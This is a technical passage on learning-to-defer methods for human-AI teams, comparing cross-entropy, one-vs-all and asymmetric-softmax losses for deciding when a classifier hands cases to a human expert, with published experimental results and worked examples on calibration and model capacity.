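On a single record, the slope of $L_{OvA}$ is $\sigma(g_k)-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ in the score for label $k$ and $\sigma(g_{\text{defer}})-\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ in the score for deferral. The human's answer $m$ appears only in the slope for deferral. Under $L_{CE}$, the slope for label $k$ is $(1+\mathbb{1}[m=y])\,p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$, so a correct human answer changes the slope for every label.

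With $L_{OvA}$, the human can affect the label scores only through network layers that the label and deferral scores share. Learning to predict when the radiologist is right changes the representation in those layers, which changes the label scores. A linear model has no shared layers, so it would learn the same classifier whether the radiologist is excellent or just guesses. In that case, $L_{OvA}$ amounts to compare-confidence with a one-vs-all classifier. This weakens the main argument for joint training, that the classifier can give up accuracy on cases the human handles well, especially when the model is small.

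The separation also means that the label probabilities don't have to add up to one unless the training loss is at its minimum, so two diagnoses could both get 0.6. Verma and Nalisnick call this the main downside of their method and use only the probability of the top label. They accept this limitation because calibrating the whole distribution over labels is nearly impossible anyway.

### The 2022 experiments

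In a second CIFAR-10 test, the simulated human was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three. Verma and Nalisnick compared three estimates of the human's accuracy, including the raw deferral output $p_{\text{defer}}$, and repeated the test with a human who always guessed and with random training labels. The table gives the calibration errors in per cent.

| Human | Training labels | $\hat q_{OvA}$ | $\hat q_{CE}$ | $p_{\text{defer}}$ |
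|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Real | 1.68 | 3.32 | 37.15 |
| Guessing | Real | 0.68 | 3.72 | 2.83 |
| Useful | Random | 2.05 | 2.07 | 39.06 |
| Guessing | Random | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The softmax output is at most one half at the minimum of the loss, so software that shows it as the human's chance of being right would be badly wrong for a good human.

The one-vs-all loss improved the calibration of the classifier's own confidence much less. With a useful human and real labels, the calibration error for the top label was 6.92% with the one-vs-all loss and 7.92% with $L_{CE}$. The rejector compares the classifier's probability with the human's, so an overconfident classifier will keep cases it should defer, even if the estimate for the human is perfect.

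Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides a model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. Verma and Nalisnick applied it to the one-vs-all rejector, and system accuracy rose slightly. They know of no general way to fit such a correction for $\hat q_{CE}$, because its range is unlimited and its scores depend on each other.

The skin lesion experiment used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images in seven categories. The "human" was a second neural network that also received information such as the patient's age and sex, and it was right on 74% of the images. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions of estimated and true error risks was 8.02 with the one-vs-all loss and 26.72 with $L_{CE}$. This distance measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other.

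They also measured system error on the skin lesions, on 10,000 galaxy images and on tweets labelled for hate speech, under various limits on the share of cases the system could defer. They plotted the results as error curves without printing the values. The one-vs-all loss had the lowest error for galaxies and hate speech, and was competitive with the other methods for skin lesions. Those methods included $L_{CE}$ with $\alpha=1$, a confidence threshold and a method that learns the deferral policy separately for each limit. Simulated humans supplied the answers here too, so the 2022 results establish little about real people.

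Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, printed error rates for the same hate-speech dataset:

| Limit on deferral | System error, $L_{CE}$ | System error, $L_{OvA}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 25.5% | 16.5% |
| 20% of cases | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| 30% of cases | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| No limit | 8.7% | 9.6% |

The one-vs-all loss is far better when the human has little time. Under a tight limit, the classifier has to handle cases that the system would otherwise have deferred, and the classifier trained with $L_{CE}$ does poorly on them. The one-vs-all loss's small disadvantage without a limit is doubtful. The one-vs-all system deferred only 23% of cases when there was no limit, so a limit of 30% shouldn't have changed its error.

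### The reply in defence of softmax

Cao and colleagues argue that $\hat q_{CE}$ is unbounded because the underlying loss is symmetric, not because it uses softmax. A classification loss is symmetric if it treats all its outputs alike, so renumbering the classes changes nothing. $L_{CE}$ applies such a loss once with the true label as the target and, if the human is right, once more with "defer" as the target. Any Bayes-consistent loss built this way from a symmetric loss has an unbounded estimate of the human's accuracy, if it has one at all.

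A one-vs-all loss built in the same way as $L_{CE}$ would have the same problem. On a record the human got right, the part for the true label would contain $\phi(-g_{\text{defer}})$, because "defer" isn't the true label, and the part for deferral would contain $\phi(g_{\text{defer}})$. The sigmoid of the deferral score would then settle at $q/(1+q)$ instead of $q$, as $p_{\text{defer}}$ does under $L_{CE}$. $L_{OvA}$ avoids this by leaving out $\phi(-g_{\text{defer}})$ on records the human got right, which makes it asymmetric.

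Cao and colleagues construct an asymmetric version of softmax with the same advantage. The label probabilities come from a softmax over the $K$ labels only, and the deferral score gets a formula of its own:

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{\exp g_k}{\sum_{j=1}^K\exp g_j},\qquad
\tilde q=\frac{\exp g_{\text{defer}}}{\exp g_{\text{defer}}+\sum_{j=1}^K\exp g_j-\max_{j\le K}\exp g_j}.$$

The loss adds the ordinary cross-entropy for the label to a yes/no loss for the human:

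$$L_{ASM}=-\log\tilde p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log\tilde q-\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\log(1-\tilde q).$$

Subtracting the maximum keeps the scores comparable. Let $S$ be the sum of the exponentials of all label scores except the highest, and let $t$ be the exponential of the highest score. The top label's probability is then $t/(t+S)$, and replacing $t$ with the exponential of the deferral score gives $\tilde q$. Because $t/(t+S)$ increases with $t$, the deferral score is above the top label score exactly when $\tilde q$ is above the top label's probability.

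On the 100 films, the label exponentials can be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes $S=0.4$. An estimate of 0.7 for the human requires a deferral exponential of 0.93, since $0.93/(0.93+0.4)=0.7$. This is above the top label's 0.6, so the model defers. If the human had a 60% chance of being right, the deferral exponential would be exactly 0.6 and would tie with the top label.

The loss is Bayes-consistent, and the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss bounds both the excess system error and the classifier's own excess error over all cases. When the surrogate loss is near its minimum, the classifier must therefore be good even on cases it would normally defer, which helps if the human is unavailable.

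Cao and colleagues used CIFAR-100 with a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on 60 of its 100 classes and guessed on the rest. They also used hate speech data, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs with human answers. Each cell gives system error, coverage and the calibration error of the estimate for the human, all in per cent.

| Data | $L_{CE}$ | $L_{OvA}$ | $L_{ASM}$ |
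|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 24.1 / 60.3 / 18.7 | 22.8 / 79.8 / 6.1 | 22.5 / 92.6 / 5.6 |
| Hate speech | 8.7 / 70.2 / 4.0 | 9.6 / 77.2 / 1.7 | 8.1 / 82.0 / 1.5 |
| ImageNet-16H | 15.1 / 26.4 / 22.9 | 14.2 / 21.6 / 11.6 | 12.6 / 39.5 / 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10H | 3.8 / 41.3 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 92.8 / 1.0 | 3.7 / 94.2 / 0.9 |

The asymmetric softmax has the lowest error and the highest coverage in every row. Its gain in accuracy is often small, but it can send far fewer cases to the human. On CIFAR-10H, training with $L_{CE}$ led to 59% of the images being deferred, compared with only 6% for $L_{ASM}$, at nearly the same error. When the simulated human on CIFAR-100 was right 94% of the time on the 60 classes, $L_{CE}$ had a slightly lower error than $L_{ASM}$ (18.7% against 19.3%) but deferred about 60% of the images instead of 15%.

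The experiments support the symmetry explanation less clearly. The symmetric one-vs-all loss had a calibration error of 1.77% on hate speech and 11.68% on ImageNet-16H, almost the same as $L_{OvA}$, and did noticeably worse only on some of the other tests. Its estimate is also unbounded, so unboundedness alone can't explain why $L_{CE}$ did so badly on those two datasets. Another cause may be that all the outputs of $L_{CE}$ share a single unit of probability, so raising one lowers the others.

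Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, criticise both repairs. With $L_{OvA}$, several labels can have probabilities above one half during training, so comparing the highest with the human's is unreliable. With $L_{ASM}$, the label scores appear in the formula for $\tilde q$. If the human was right and $\tilde q$ is too low, training can raise it by lowering the scores of labels below the top one, which may include the true label. The effect averages out at the minimum but disturbs individual training steps.

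Their alternative uses a plain softmax for the labels and a plain sigmoid $u=\sigma(s)$ for the human, where $s$ is a separate score. For one human the loss is

$$-\log p_y-\lambda\big(\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log u+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\log(1-u)\big),$$

with $p$ now a softmax over the labels only and $\lambda>0$ a weight that doesn't change the minimiser. The rejector compares the two probabilities directly instead of the scores. This is very close to compare-confidence, and if the two parts share no layers it is the same method. The experiments by Montreuil and colleagues are about systems with several experts, so they don't settle which loss is best for one human.

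### What a low calibration error leaves open

A calibrated estimate of the human's accuracy can still be useless for deferral. In the earlier example with two equally common kinds of film, the classifier is right on 95% of A films and 60% of B films, while the human is right on 99% of A films and 50% of B films. A model that estimates the human's accuracy as 74.5% on every film has zero calibration error, because 74.5% is the human's overall accuracy. But it keeps the A films and defers the B films, which gives a system accuracy of 72.5%. Doing the opposite would give 79.5%, the best possible division.

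The estimate must separate the cases the human gets right from those they get wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls this discrimination, as distinct from calibration, and reports datasets on which an AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. A check of the human-accuracy estimate should therefore include the calibration error within each group of cases, with the cases grouped by something that may affect the human's skill, such as film type or hospital ward. In the example, the error within each group would be 24.5 percentage points.

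Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the rejector must be calibrated on groups fine enough to locate where the human is better and where the model is. The more expert the human, the finer these groups must be. If the human uses information the system can't observe, no estimate based on $x$ can be fine enough.

Suppose a radiologist knows the medical history of half the patients and reads 95% of their films correctly, but only 65% of the other patients' films. A rejector that sees only the film can at best estimate the radiologist's accuracy as 80% for every patient. If the classifier is right on 85% of both groups, the rejector never defers and the system's accuracy stays at 85%. Deferring only the patients whose history the radiologist knows would raise it to 90%. Changing the loss can't supply the missing information, so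 $x$ must also include whether the radiologist knows the patient's history.

Calibration can also become outdated when the expert's accuracy changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they recognised as healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. An estimate that is right on average over the day would be too low at the start of this decline and too high at the end.

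Their method extends $L_{CE}$ with a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, so that the deferral score can depend on how the human has done recently. In use, the system receives feedback on the human's answers only for deferred cases that someone later verifies. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the method consistently had higher system accuracy than a system with no information about time. The humans were simulated, although for the photographs their changes in accuracy followed those of real annotators.

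### Choosing between the losses

$L_{OvA}$ is the better of the two standard losses for a system that must report the human's chance of being right, or whose human can take only a few cases. It needs no new architecture, and Verma and Nalisnick found no need for a weight like $\alpha$. They warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse with little data or very unequal class sizes, so a hospital with a few hundred films of a rare disease should compare both losses.

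$L_{CE}$ is a reasonable choice when only the decision matters and human time is plentiful, since its system error was often close to that of the alternatives. It also lets the human's answers directly influence the label scores, which $L_{OvA}$ does not. A small classifier that has to specialise needs some influence of this kind, but that doesn't guarantee that training will find the best division of work.

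The asymmetric softmax is worth including in any comparison because its label probabilities are normalised, its estimate of the human's accuracy is bounded, and it did best in most of the tests by Cao and colleagues.

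## Why expressive models can divide the work well

Minimising either $L_{CE}$ or $L_{OvA}$ gives the best deferral rule if the model can set its scores separately at every $x$. A large neural network with plenty of training data can nearly do this, so training it with either loss can divide the work so that the classifier and the human complement each other.

An approximate fit is enough, because the decision depends only on which score is highest. Suppose every probability from an $L_{OvA}$ model is within $\delta$ of its true value. If the model chooses action $a$ over action $b$, its estimate for $a$ is at least as high as its estimate for $b$, so the true chance that $a$ is right is at most $2\delta$ below the true chance that $b$ is right. With estimates within 0.02, no decision loses more than 4 percentage points of accuracy. Under $L_{CE}$, the ideal outputs are the true probabilities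 divided by $1+q(x)$. This divisor is at most 2, so an error of $\delta$ in the outputs can lower accuracy by up to $4\delta$.

A network this flexible, however, has little need for joint training.

### Routing and adaptation

Deferral can improve a team in two ways. *Routing* sends each case to whichever of the classifier and the human is more likely to be right. *Adaptation* changes the classifier, trading accuracy on cases the human handles for accuracy on the rest.

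In the earlier example with two kinds of film, routing raised accuracy from the human's 85% to 92.5%, and adaptation added another 2 points by making the classifier more accurate on A films and less accurate on B films. If a larger model can reach 99% on A films and 60% on B films at once, ordinary training on all films finds this classifier, and routing alone then gives 94.5%. Adaptation adds nothing more, because the classifier can improve on A films without getting worse on B films.

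With unlimited capacity and data, a classifier can learn the best label at every $x$, because that label doesn't depend on who answers the other cases. Compare-confidence is also Bayes-consistent, so it reaches the same rule as $L_{CE}$ and $L_{OvA}$. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) makes the same point about two-stage training, which can match joint training if the first stage already produces the policy joint training would choose.

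Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, worked out when adaptation helps. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of a classifier that minimises its average loss $\ell$ over all cases, and let $V$ be the cases that the best rejector for this classifier sends to the human. Some other classifier gives a better team if

$$\int_{V}\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(h_\theta(x),y)\,\big|\,x\big]_{\theta=\theta_0}\,dP(x)\neq 0,$$

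that is, if the slope of the classifier's loss, averaged over the deferred cases, isn't zero. At $\theta_0$ the slopes from the kept and the deferred cases cancel. If the deferred cases have a slope, the kept cases have an equal and opposite one, and a small change in the parameters lowers the loss on the kept cases. The same change raises the loss on the deferred cases, but that costs nothing because the human answers them. A classifier with unlimited capacity has already reached the lowest possible loss at each $x$, so its slope is zero on any set of cases.

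Their example is a small regression problem. The true values follow a gentle S-curve on half of the input range and a steep one on the other half, but the model can produce only one S-curve. The human's answers are the true values plus noise that varies in strength across the range.

| Model trained for | Rejector | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | None, the model always answers | 0.0053 |
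| All cases | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| Its own share | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| Its own share | Best for the model trained on all cases | 0.0031 |

Routing reduces the error from 0.0053 to 0.0020, and adaptation then more than halves the remaining error. The last row shows that an adapted model with an outdated rejector does worse than a model that was never adapted, because the rejector still sends it cases it is no longer trained to handle. Retraining a classifier for its share of the work therefore requires refitting the rejector as well.

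A hospital can use the same idea to check whether its classifier would gain from further adaptation. It can continue training the classifier on only the films the classifier keeps, then measure the error on new films of that kind. If the error doesn't fall, joint training probably wouldn't help much.

### The 2020 experiments

Compare-confidence reaches the same rule in the limit, so any advantage of $L_{CE}$ must come from limited data, limited capacity or the details of training. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two methods on several datasets.

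The CIFAR-10 experiment used a 28-layer network that classified 90.47% of test images correctly by itself. Its accuracy was deliberately limited by using a smaller version of the network and no data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). The simulated human was always right on $k$ of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The table gives system accuracy in per cent for five values of $k$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the label term for examples the human gets right.

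| Classes the human knows | $L_{CE}$ | $L_{CE}^{\alpha}$, $\alpha=0.5$ | Compare-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.41 | 90.92 | 90.47 |
| 3 | 91.47 | 91.94 | 90.71 |
| 5 | 93.40 | 93.66 | 92.52 |
| 7 | 96.49 | 97.11 | 95.50 |
| 9 | 97.70 | 99.00 | 98.05 |

Mozannar and Sontag report an average advantage of 1.01 points for the version with $\alpha=0.5$, which isn't Bayes-consistent. Plain $L_{CE}$ was ahead by only about 0.45 points on average over the ten values of $k$.

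The distortion from $\alpha=0.5$ happens to be harmless with this human. On the classes the human knows, the lower label weight makes the model defer to someone who is never wrong. On the other classes the human is right only 10% of the time, so the classifier still keeps the images. A real radiologist's skill doesn't divide so neatly by class, so the extra half point may not carry over.

A third method trained the rejector just to recognise the classes the human knows and defer those images. With five such classes it reached only 90.64%. Deferring exactly those classes would be best if the rejector and classifier were perfect, but this rejector made mistakes and did not use the classifier's confidence.

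The advantage of $L_{CE}$ was much larger with little data. With $k=5$ and only 2,000 training images, it reached 70.12% and compare-confidence 62.33%.

On CIFAR-100, the simulated human was right 94% of the time on $k$ of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. $L_{CE}$ was ahead by 1.60 points on average for $k$ between 30 and 90, and about level for other values of $k$.

In the CIFAR-10H experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated the human more realistically, drawing each answer at random from about fifty crowd workers' answers for that image. This simulated human was right 95.22% of the time. Only 5,000 training images had human answers, while another 50,000 had labels alone. $L_{CE}$ with filled-in human answers reached 96.29% accuracy, while compare-confidence reached 95.09%, no better than the human alone.

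The methods nearly tied on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The simulated human's accuracy depended on whether the tweet was in African-American English. When the human was less accurate on those tweets, $L_{CE}$ reached 92.91% accuracy and compare-confidence 92.42%. When the human was less accurate on the other tweets, compare-confidence reached 90.60% and $L_{CE}$ 90.42%. An ideal rejector that knew the human's accuracy on each group was at most 0.8 points better than either method, so neither had much room to improve.

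### One network or two

Mozannar and Sontag's main explanation is that compare-confidence has to train two networks from the same records, while $L_{CE}$ trains only one. The result with 2,000 images fits this explanation, but other results don't. $L_{CE}$ did just as well with a separate network for the deferral score. On CIFAR-10H, the winning method also trained two networks, because it needed one to fill in the missing human answers.

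The two methods also deferred very different numbers of images, as the coverage figures show (all values in per cent).

| Experiment | System accuracy, $L_{CE}$ | System accuracy, compare-confidence | Coverage, $L_{CE}$ | Coverage, compare-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $k=5$, 50,000 images | 93.40 | 92.52 | 71.35 | 72.12 |
| CIFAR-10, $k=5$, 2,000 images | 70.12 | 62.33 | 35.87 | 72.93 |
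| CIFAR-100, $k=50$ | 83.80 | 81.92 | 74.52 | 86.71 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.29 | 95.09 | 51.67 | 79.48 |

With 2,000 images, compare-confidence deferred only 27% of the test images, although the human was perfect on half of the test set. So at least 23% of the test images went to the classifier even though the human would have been right on them. The classifier was right on just 59% of the images it received.

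Overconfidence could produce this pattern, since a network that has memorised a small training set often assigns probabilities near 1 to wrong answers on new images. If so, temperature scaling or a better threshold might close much of the gap without joint training. Mozannar and Sontag describe temperature scaling for their X-ray baselines, but not for CIFAR-10.

The extra deferrals also have a price. On CIFAR-10H, $L_{CE}$ gained 1.2 points but needed about 28 more human answers per 100 images.

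The X-ray experiment, which used a pre-trained network, is a better test because Mozannar and Sontag calibrated the baselines and compared all methods at equal coverage. The simulated radiologist was always right on films that showed support devices and right on 70% of the others. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random film with the finding gets a higher score than a random film without it. The best area for $L_{CE}^{\alpha}$ was higher than the best for compare-confidence on all five findings, by 0.016 to 0.043. The gap therefore remained even with pre-training, calibration and equal coverage.

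Training one network instead of two can't fully explain this gap either. More data should then have closed it, but the baselines levelled off as the training set grew while $L_{CE}^{\alpha}$ kept improving. The human's uneven strengths also don't seem to be the whole cause. For enlarged hearts, the average gap over all levels of coverage was 0.027 with this radiologist and 0.024 with one who was right on 70% of all films. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since Mozannar and Sontag chose $\alpha$ to maximise the same measure on validation data.

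### How far separate training can fall behind

Charusaie and colleagues asked how much accuracy separate training can lose, in the worst case, compared with joint training. They assumed two labels, unlimited data and exact minimisation of errors, so their analysis excludes problems caused by surrogate losses. Separate training picks the classifier with the fewest errors over all cases and then the best rejector for it, while joint training picks the best pair.

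Joint and separate training can differ when there are four kinds of film at the corners of a square and opposite corners have the same label. A linear classifier can then get at most three corners right. The human is right at only one corner, say the lower left. Joint training picks a line that is wrong only at the lower left and defers that corner to the human, so the system makes no errors. Separate training picks the line that is wrong only at the rarest corner. If that is the upper right, with 24% of the films, the human can't correct the mistake, and the system error is 24%. A more flexible classifier would get all four corners right, and both methods would have zero error.

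The general result measures flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which a model class can assign every possible combination of two labels. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane. Let $d_H$ be the VC dimension of the classifier class $\mathcal H$ and $d_R$ that of the rejector class $\mathcal R$. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta(d_H,d_R)=\inf_{\mathcal H,\mathcal R}\;\sup_{\text{data, human}}\Big[L_{0\text{-}1}(h_{\text{sep}},r_{\text{sep}})-L_{0\text{-}1}(h_{\text{joint}},r_{\text{joint}})\Big],$$

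the gap for the least favourable data and human, when the model classes are the best ones with those dimensions. Charusaie and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\;\le\;\Delta(d_H,d_R)\;\le\;\frac{d_R}{d_H}.$$

The lower bound applies to every choice of model classes. It is 25 points for $d_H=3$ and 0.1 points for $d_H=999$. The gap for the square approaches 25 points as its four corners become equally common. The upper bound applies only to well-chosen classes, so with $d_R=10$ and $d_H=1000$, some pair of classes keeps the gap within 1 point for any data and any human.

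These bounds support the capacity argument but are little help in estimating the gap for a particular system. Many systems use the same architecture for the classifier and the rejector, and when the rejector is as flexible as the classifier, the upper bound is 100 points, which rules nothing out. The lower bound is for the worst possible data, so the gap on a real dataset may be zero even for a small classifier.

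Charusaie and colleagues also checked the trend on CIFAR-10, with a simulated human who was perfect on five classes. As they enlarged the classifier and kept the rejector fixed, the advantage of joint training with $L_{CE}^{\alpha}$ shrank.

Their second result concerns records without human answers, which separate training can use for the classifier but joint training in its plain form can't. The error bounds contain a term for how easily the classifier class fits random labels. This term typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records. If a hospital has 50,000 films without a reading by its new radiologist and 500 with one, the term is about ten times smaller for separate training. The result assumes that the class contains the best possible classifier, and it compares upper bounds on the errors rather than the errors themselves.

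In the CIFAR-10 experiment, separate training did better than joint training when few images had human answers. Training the joint model on the labels first reduced its disadvantage but didn't remove it. A small dataset is therefore a different problem from a shortage of human answers. $L_{CE}$ did well with 2,000 images because all of them had human answers, and on CIFAR-10H it relied on filling in the missing human answers.

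### Real people and pretrained networks

In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) measured the effect of capacity using answers from real people. One task was to classify galaxies, with a single volunteer as the human and the consensus of more than 30 as the true label. The other was to find breast cancer in images of lymph nodes, with answers from pathologists working under time pressure. Unlike with $L_{CE}$, the system can combine the human's answer with its own prediction, but the comparison is again between joint and separate training. The total loss is the classification error plus a charge for each question to the human. The table shows how much joint training reduced this loss, averaged over a range of charges.

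| Network | Galaxies | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 38.9% | 4.51% |
| Two layers, 20 units | not tested | 1.82% |
| Two layers, 50 units | 9.02% | 0.03% |
| Two layers, 100 units | 8.89% | not tested |

Joint training helped the smallest networks most, as the theory suggests. On the galaxy data, though, going from 50 to 100 units barely changed the advantage of joint training, so a moderately larger network can still benefit from it.

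The lymph node results also show the model adapting to the pathologists. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group with only 10% of the images. Joint training cut the model's error rate in that group from 29% to zero, but the model made more errors on a group where the pathologists were almost perfect. The overall loss fell by only 2%. The difficult group had about 13 of the 127 images, so the improvement there amounts to about four images.

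Joint training is also more useful when avoiding some errors matters more than avoiding others. When Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer twice as heavily as a false alarm, the advantage of joint training for the 50-unit network rose from 0.03% to 1.70%.

Many recent systems start from a large pretrained network and train only a rejector on top. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) uses a network pre-trained on chest X-rays to turn each film into 2,048 numbers that the rejector can take as input. One of its rejectors predicts directly whether the human will be right, and another minimises a deferral surrogate. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), where the experts are other models, the learned rejectors take only a summary of the fixed classifier's output probabilities as input. Such a rejector can learn that the expert is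 good at cases the classifier labels as pneumonia, but not that the expert is good at a certain type of film if the classifier gives that type the same probabilities as other films.

A fixed classifier can't adapt, so training can only change which cases go to the human. The theory suggests that this does little harm if the classifier is already about as good as possible on every kind of case. A large pretrained network doesn't guarantee that it is, because a small trainable layer on top of a fixed network has far less capacity than the size of the whole network suggests.

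Montreuil and colleagues tested their loss, which is closely related to compare-confidence, on CIFAR-10H with a pretrained network and several human annotators. The system answered about 52% of the images itself and was much more accurate than either the classifier or the annotators alone. This suggests that a good pretrained network can complement human annotators with little or no adaptation. The result doesn't show how much adaptation would have helped, and no published study appears to compare joint and separate training directly using a modern pretrained network and real human answers. Compare-confidence on the same network, with both probabilities calibrated, is therefore the baseline that joint training has to beat at equal coverage.

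## Why both losses fail when the model is limited

A small classifier that works alongside a human should give up accuracy on the cases the human handles and use its capacity on the rest. Neither $L_{CE}$ nor $L_{OvA}$ reliably trains it to do this, because both penalise the classifier for mislabelling cases the system defers, even though those mistakes never affect the system error.

### The penalty on deferred cases

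Suppose the radiologist reads a film correctly, and a model with two labels gives deferral a probability of 0.98 and each label 0.01. The model defers, and its loss is $-\log 0.01-\log 0.98=4.63$. An even split, with 0.495 for the true label and 0.495 for deferral, has a loss of 1.41. The system gets this film right either way, but training pushes the model strongly toward the even split.

Rewriting the loss makes the cause easier to see. Let $\tilde p_y$ be the true label's probability in a softmax over the $K$ labels only. The full softmax gives the true label $p_y=(1-p_{\text{defer}})\,\tilde p_y$, so

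$$L_{CE}=-\log\tilde p_y-\log(1-p_{\text{defer}})-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy for the label, and it has the same weight on every record, whether or not the human was right. On a record the human got right, the sum of the other two terms is lowest at $p_{\text{defer}}=1/2$, where it is 1.39. At $p_{\text{defer}}=0.98$ it is 3.93.

The model can avoid the extra penalty for confident deferral by keeping $p_{\text{defer}}$ near one half, but it can avoid the label term only by learning the label. If the classifier can't tell the two labels apart on this film, $\tilde p_y$ is 0.5 and the loss is at least $1.39+0.69=2.08$.

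The human's answers can still influence the classifier, because $p_{\text{defer}}$ depends on the label scores as well as the deferral score. But suppose the deferral score is flexible enough to bring $p_{\text{defer}}$ to its best value, $q(x)/(1+q(x))$, at every $x$, whatever the label scores are. The last two terms then reach their minimum with any classifier, so only the ordinary cross-entropy over all the labels trains it. A limited classifier with a flexible rejector therefore learns from $L_{CE}$ what it would have learned without a human. The same is true of $L_{OvA}$, unless the label and deferral scores share layers.

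### An example with twelve cases

The following invented example is small enough to check by hand. Each case has a single feature $x$, the labels are plus and minus, and every score must be a linear function of $x$.

| Number of cases | $x$ | True label | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | plus | wrong |
| 1 | 2 | minus | wrong |
| 10 | 3 | plus | right |

Only differences between scores matter in a softmax, so we can fix the score for plus at 0. A score of $2x-3$ for minus and $6x-14$ for deferral then gives a perfect team:

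| $x$ | Plus | Minus | Deferral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −8 | Classifier answers plus, right |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | Classifier answers minus, right |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Human answers, right |

At $x=3$ the classifier alone would wrongly answer minus. Every perfect linear team has this flaw, because the score for minus must be below the score for plus at $x=1$ and above it at $x=2$. The difference between the two scores is linear, so the score for minus is above the score for plus by even more at $x=3$. The flaw is harmless because the human answers those ten cases.

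$L_{CE}$ penalises it heavily all the same. Let $a$ be the score for minus at $x=3$ and $d$ the deferral score there. The loss on each of the ten cases is

$$2\log(1+e^a+e^d)-d.$$

For a given $a$, this is lowest when $e^d=1+e^a$, where it equals $\log 4+\log(1+e^a)$. A perfect team can't have $a$ below 0, so the loss on each case is at least $\log 8=2.08$. The total loss on the ten cases is therefore at least $10\log 8=20.79$, not counting the losses at $x=1$ and $x=2$.

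The scores in the table give a total loss of 47.2, far above this limit. The label term $-\log p_y$ on the ten deferred cases accounts for 43.3 of it. Doubling all the scores makes the model more confident and leaves the team's decisions perfect, but raises the total loss to 82.8.

Now give minus a score of $1.1-1.4x$ and deferral a score of $10x-30$:

| $x$ | Plus | Minus | Deferral | Result | Loss per case |
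|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −20 | Classifier answers plus, right | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.7 | −10 | Classifier answers plus, wrong | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0 | −3.1 | 0 | Model defers on the tie, human right | 1.43 |

The total loss is 16.73, within 0.01 of the lowest that linear scores can reach. This team gets one case in twelve wrong, yet its loss is well below that of any perfect team. A team that makes more errors can also have a lower loss than any perfect team. If the minus label's scores are 3, 0 and −3 at the three points and the deferral scores are −10, −5 and 0, the classifier is wrong at $x=1$ and has a tie between the labels at $x=2$, but the total loss is still only 18.10.

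The failure doesn't depend on the ten deferred cases outnumbering the others. With a single case at $x=3$, the team with the lowest loss still answers plus at $x=2$.

$L_{OvA}$ leads to the same decisions. Its classifier is a logistic regression on the twelve labels, which assigns the label plus a probability of about 0.58 at $x=1$, 0.85 at $x=2$ and 0.96 at $x=3$. The estimate of the human's accuracy approaches 0 at the first two points and 1 at the third. So the system defers the ten cases at $x=3$, answers plus at $x=2$, and errs on one case in twelve.

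Neither loss has this problem if the scores can also use $x^2$. The classifier can then get all twelve labels right, and raising accuracy at $x=3$ no longer lowers accuracy at $x=2$.

### The published proof

Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that $L_{CE}$ isn't realizable-consistent, using a different construction. The data fall into four regions, there are three possible labels, and the human is right only in region 0. Each of the four scores (one per label and one for deferral) equals a number $c$ on one region and 0 on the other three. Training sets $c$ and the region for each score.

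Label 0 is the true label in regions 0 and 2, but its score can cover only one of them. The perfect team uses that score for region 2 and defers region 0 to the human. Another team also defers region 0 but uses the score there, so nothing identifies region 2. The table compares the two teams' losses for $c=2$.

| Region | Share of cases | True label | Loss, perfect team | Loss, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
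| 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 2.68 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Average | | | 1.22 | 0.96 |

The alternative has the lower loss because region 0 is three times as common as region 2. The alternative's scores are all equal in region 2, so it can only guess a label or defer to a human who is wrong there.

The proof must also rule out that some other value of $c$ favours the perfect team. The perfect team's loss minus the alternative's is 0 at $c=0$, and its slope in $c$ is

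$$\frac{0.375\,(e^{2c}-e^c+2)}{(1+e^c)(3+e^c)},$$

which is always positive. The alternative therefore has the lower loss for every positive $c$. A negative $c$ can't give a perfect team, so no perfect team minimises $L_{CE}$.

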